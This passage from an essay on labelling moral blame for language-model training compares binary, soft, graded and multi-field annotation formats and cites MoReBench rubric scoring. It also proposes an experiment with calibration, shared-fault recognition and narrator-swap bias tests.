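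The excuse "had no duty to prevent it" is meant for such cases. It is easy to check whether the field works by using pairs of stories that differ only in a harmless choice by the victim, such as walking home instead of taking a taxi before a robbery. If the victim's level is higher in the story where they walk, either the annotators or the model are assigning blame for that choice. Instructions should also separate imprudence from wrongdoing, as the judges in *Pennington* did.

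### False precision and cost

Percentages can also make a judgment look more exact than the reasoning behind it. *DaG LLM ver 1.0* (2023), a paper on a Korean language model, includes a sample answer about a collision at a junction. The headline puts 60 percent of the fault on the user and 40 percent on the other driver. In the explanation, however, the basic division is 80 to 20, which then becomes 60 to 40, and the other driver's share may rise by up to 10 points.

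Using bands or named levels reduces this problem, and so does reporting the spread of answers. "Most annotators put Ben's share between 40 and 60 percent" describes the invented answers more faithfully than their average of 51.3 percent does.

The most practical objection to the full form is its cost. Suppose an annotator takes 60 seconds to read a story, 10 seconds to give each verdict or level, and another 60 seconds to fill in the remaining fields. A binary label on one person takes 70 seconds and the full form takes 140, so the same budget buys half as many full forms as binary labels. Adding only a second person's verdict to the binary label brings the total to 80 seconds, because the annotator has already read the story.

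A detailed form may be worth using even if it halves the number of labels. In experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues, asking the wrong kind of question did as much damage as losing at least half of the data, though they were comparing facts with judgments, not simple labels with detailed ones. A project could also collect the full form for a tenth of its stories and two quick verdicts for the rest.

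### Scoring the reasoning, or writing principles

Experts can grade a model's reasoning about a story instead of labeling the people in it. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) describes a test with 1,000 moral scenarios and 23,018 criteria, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a critically harmful point, to +3, for a critically important one. Another language model checks whether the reasoning meets each criterion, and the score combines the weights of the criteria it meets.

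For the first version of the bicycle story, one criterion might be "notes that Ana knew about the brake" (+3) and another "blames Ben for not testing a brake he had no reason to doubt" (−2). Each criterion is a yes-or-no label, but 23 of them per story can record more detail than one. They can also catch a right answer given for a bad reason, which a single verdict cannot. The models tested met over 80 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes but fewer than half of those about logical process, such as weighing one consideration against another.

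The scores have weaknesses as a replacement for labels. An answer could mention every relevant fact and still blame Ana far too much. The score isn't a probability, so it can't be calibrated against anyone's verdicts. The language model that checks the criteria makes mistakes, with an F1 score of 76 percent. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, although MoReBench has a second score that corrects for length. Rubrics would work best alongside the multi-field label, whose excuses and missing facts could supply many of the rubrics' criteria.

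Developers can also train models from written principles. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. A developer can have a model compare draft answers with such a document, then train it on the drafts that fit best. Unlike a label, a principle comes with reasons and applies to stories that nobody has annotated. For example, "Do not blame people for harm they could not have foreseen" would settle the no-fault version of the bicycle story without annotators having to vote on it.

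The same principle doesn't determine how serious it is to forget a faulty brake, or how many people would disagree. A document also can't show whether a model applies the principle correctly, so someone still has to check the model's answers against human judgments of particular cases. Since current models can already reproduce most ordinary moral verdicts, multi-field labels may be more useful for testing than for training, whichever method a developer prefers.

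### The same stories and the same budget

No experiment so far has trained identical models on binary and richer moral labels and compared the results. The design below would do this with five label formats, all applied to the same 2,000 unfiltered stories. Each format adds one kind of information to the previous one. Under the time estimates above, each format gets 1,120 seconds of annotation per story.

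| Format | What annotators judge | Annotators per story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | Whether the narrator was at fault, keeping only the majority | 16 |
| Soft | The same question, keeping all votes | 16 |
| Two soft verdicts | Whether each person was at fault, keeping all votes | 14 |
| Graded | Each person's level of fault | 14 |
| Multi-field | The full form | 8 |

The third format is a control. Without it, a success for graded or multi-field labels could be due to just asking about the second person, which takes only 10 seconds. The last format collects more detail from fewer annotators. If people are evenly split on whether Ben was at fault, the standard error of the vote is about 18 percentage points with eight annotators and 12.5 with 16.

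The first two formats use the same votes, so the experiment needs four rounds of annotation, about 2,500 hours in total. The researchers would then train several copies of one current model on each format, to allow for chance, and keep an untrained copy for comparison. Using a current model should also make this a fairer test of soft labels than the Scruples experiment, which used older models.

In the first test, a new panel of 50 people judges each of 500 unseen stories, with different kinds of story appearing in their usual proportions. The model predicts what fraction of the panel will find each person at fault. The researchers check these predictions for calibration and compute a Brier score, using the panel's vote distribution as the target. The panel also rates how serious each fault is, so the researchers can check whether the model distinguishes minor faults from serious ones when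 everyone agrees that somebody did wrong.

The second test is recognition of shared fault and faultlessness. It needs its own stories, because both verdicts are rare. Writers produce 250 stories for each of the four combinations of fault, and the researchers keep those on which most of another panel agrees. For shared fault, the score is

recognition = share of shared-fault stories called "both" − share of other stories called "both"

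A model that recognizes 70 percent of the shared-fault stories and wrongly answers "both" for 10 percent of the others scores 60 points. A model that always answers "both" scores 100 − 100 = 0. The same formula works for faultlessness, where a model that excuses everybody scores 0. The test questions should be worded differently from all the training formats, so that no format has an advantage because its wording is familiar.

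### Swapping the narrator

The third test measures whether a model's judgment of Ben depends on who tells the story. Writers prepare two first-person accounts of each event, one told by Ana and one by Ben, and a checker confirms that both contain the same relevant facts. Wang found that important details easily go missing when the narrator changes, so this check is essential.

The accounts should still sound like people defending themselves. *An NLP Approach to a Specific Type of Texts*, a study of drivers' reports to their insurers, describes drivers playing down their responsibility by accusing the other driver of abnormal behavior or by citing circumstances they could not have foreseen. Ben might stress that Ana said nothing, and Ana might stress that the hill was steep and Ben was going fast, but each account should mention both facts.

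For each person, the model estimates the probability of being at fault under both accounts. The narrator advantage is the difference:

narrator advantage = probability when the other person narrates − probability when this person narrates

| Person judged | Ana narrates | Ben narrates | Narrator advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

This model favors the narrator by 30 percentage points. A model that is harder on narrators would have a negative result. Because positive and negative differences can cancel out, the researchers should also report the average absolute difference, minus the variation they get from giving the model the same account twice.

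The two-sided test by Cheng and colleagues counts how often a model clears both people, which is the correct answer when neither did wrong. Here, a model has a narrator advantage of 0 if it clears both people under both accounts or blames both under both accounts. A model that always answers 0.5 would score 0 too, so a good result counts only if the model also does well on the other two tests.

### Results that would favor each format

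The researchers should decide before training what counts as a meaningful difference. For recognition, 10 percentage points would be reasonable, since a rate of 70 percent measured on 250 stories has a margin of error of about 6 points.

| Result | Best choice |
| --- | --- |
| No trained model beats the untrained one | None for training; keep the labels for testing |
| All formats improve the model about equally | Binary, which needs the least storage and the simplest training |
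| Soft labels improve calibration, and the later formats add nothing | Soft |
| A second verdict improves recognition, and levels add nothing | Two soft verdicts |
| Levels improve predictions of severity without making the other results worse | Graded |
| The full form improves recognition or reduces the narrator advantage, despite having fewer annotators | Multi-field |

The second verdict will probably produce most of any gain in recognition, because it adds what a single label on the narrator leaves out. Levels are the most likely to help with severity. The effect of the excuse field is the hardest to predict. It could help a model learn why Ana is blameless when the brake fails without warning, or it could train the model to accept any excuse a narrator offers, which would appear as a larger narrator advantage.

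If the multi-field label performs better, the researchers should retrain the model with one field removed at a time. If the gain turns out to come from the excuses alone, they could drop the fields for missing facts and shares of blame, and use the time saved to add more annotators.
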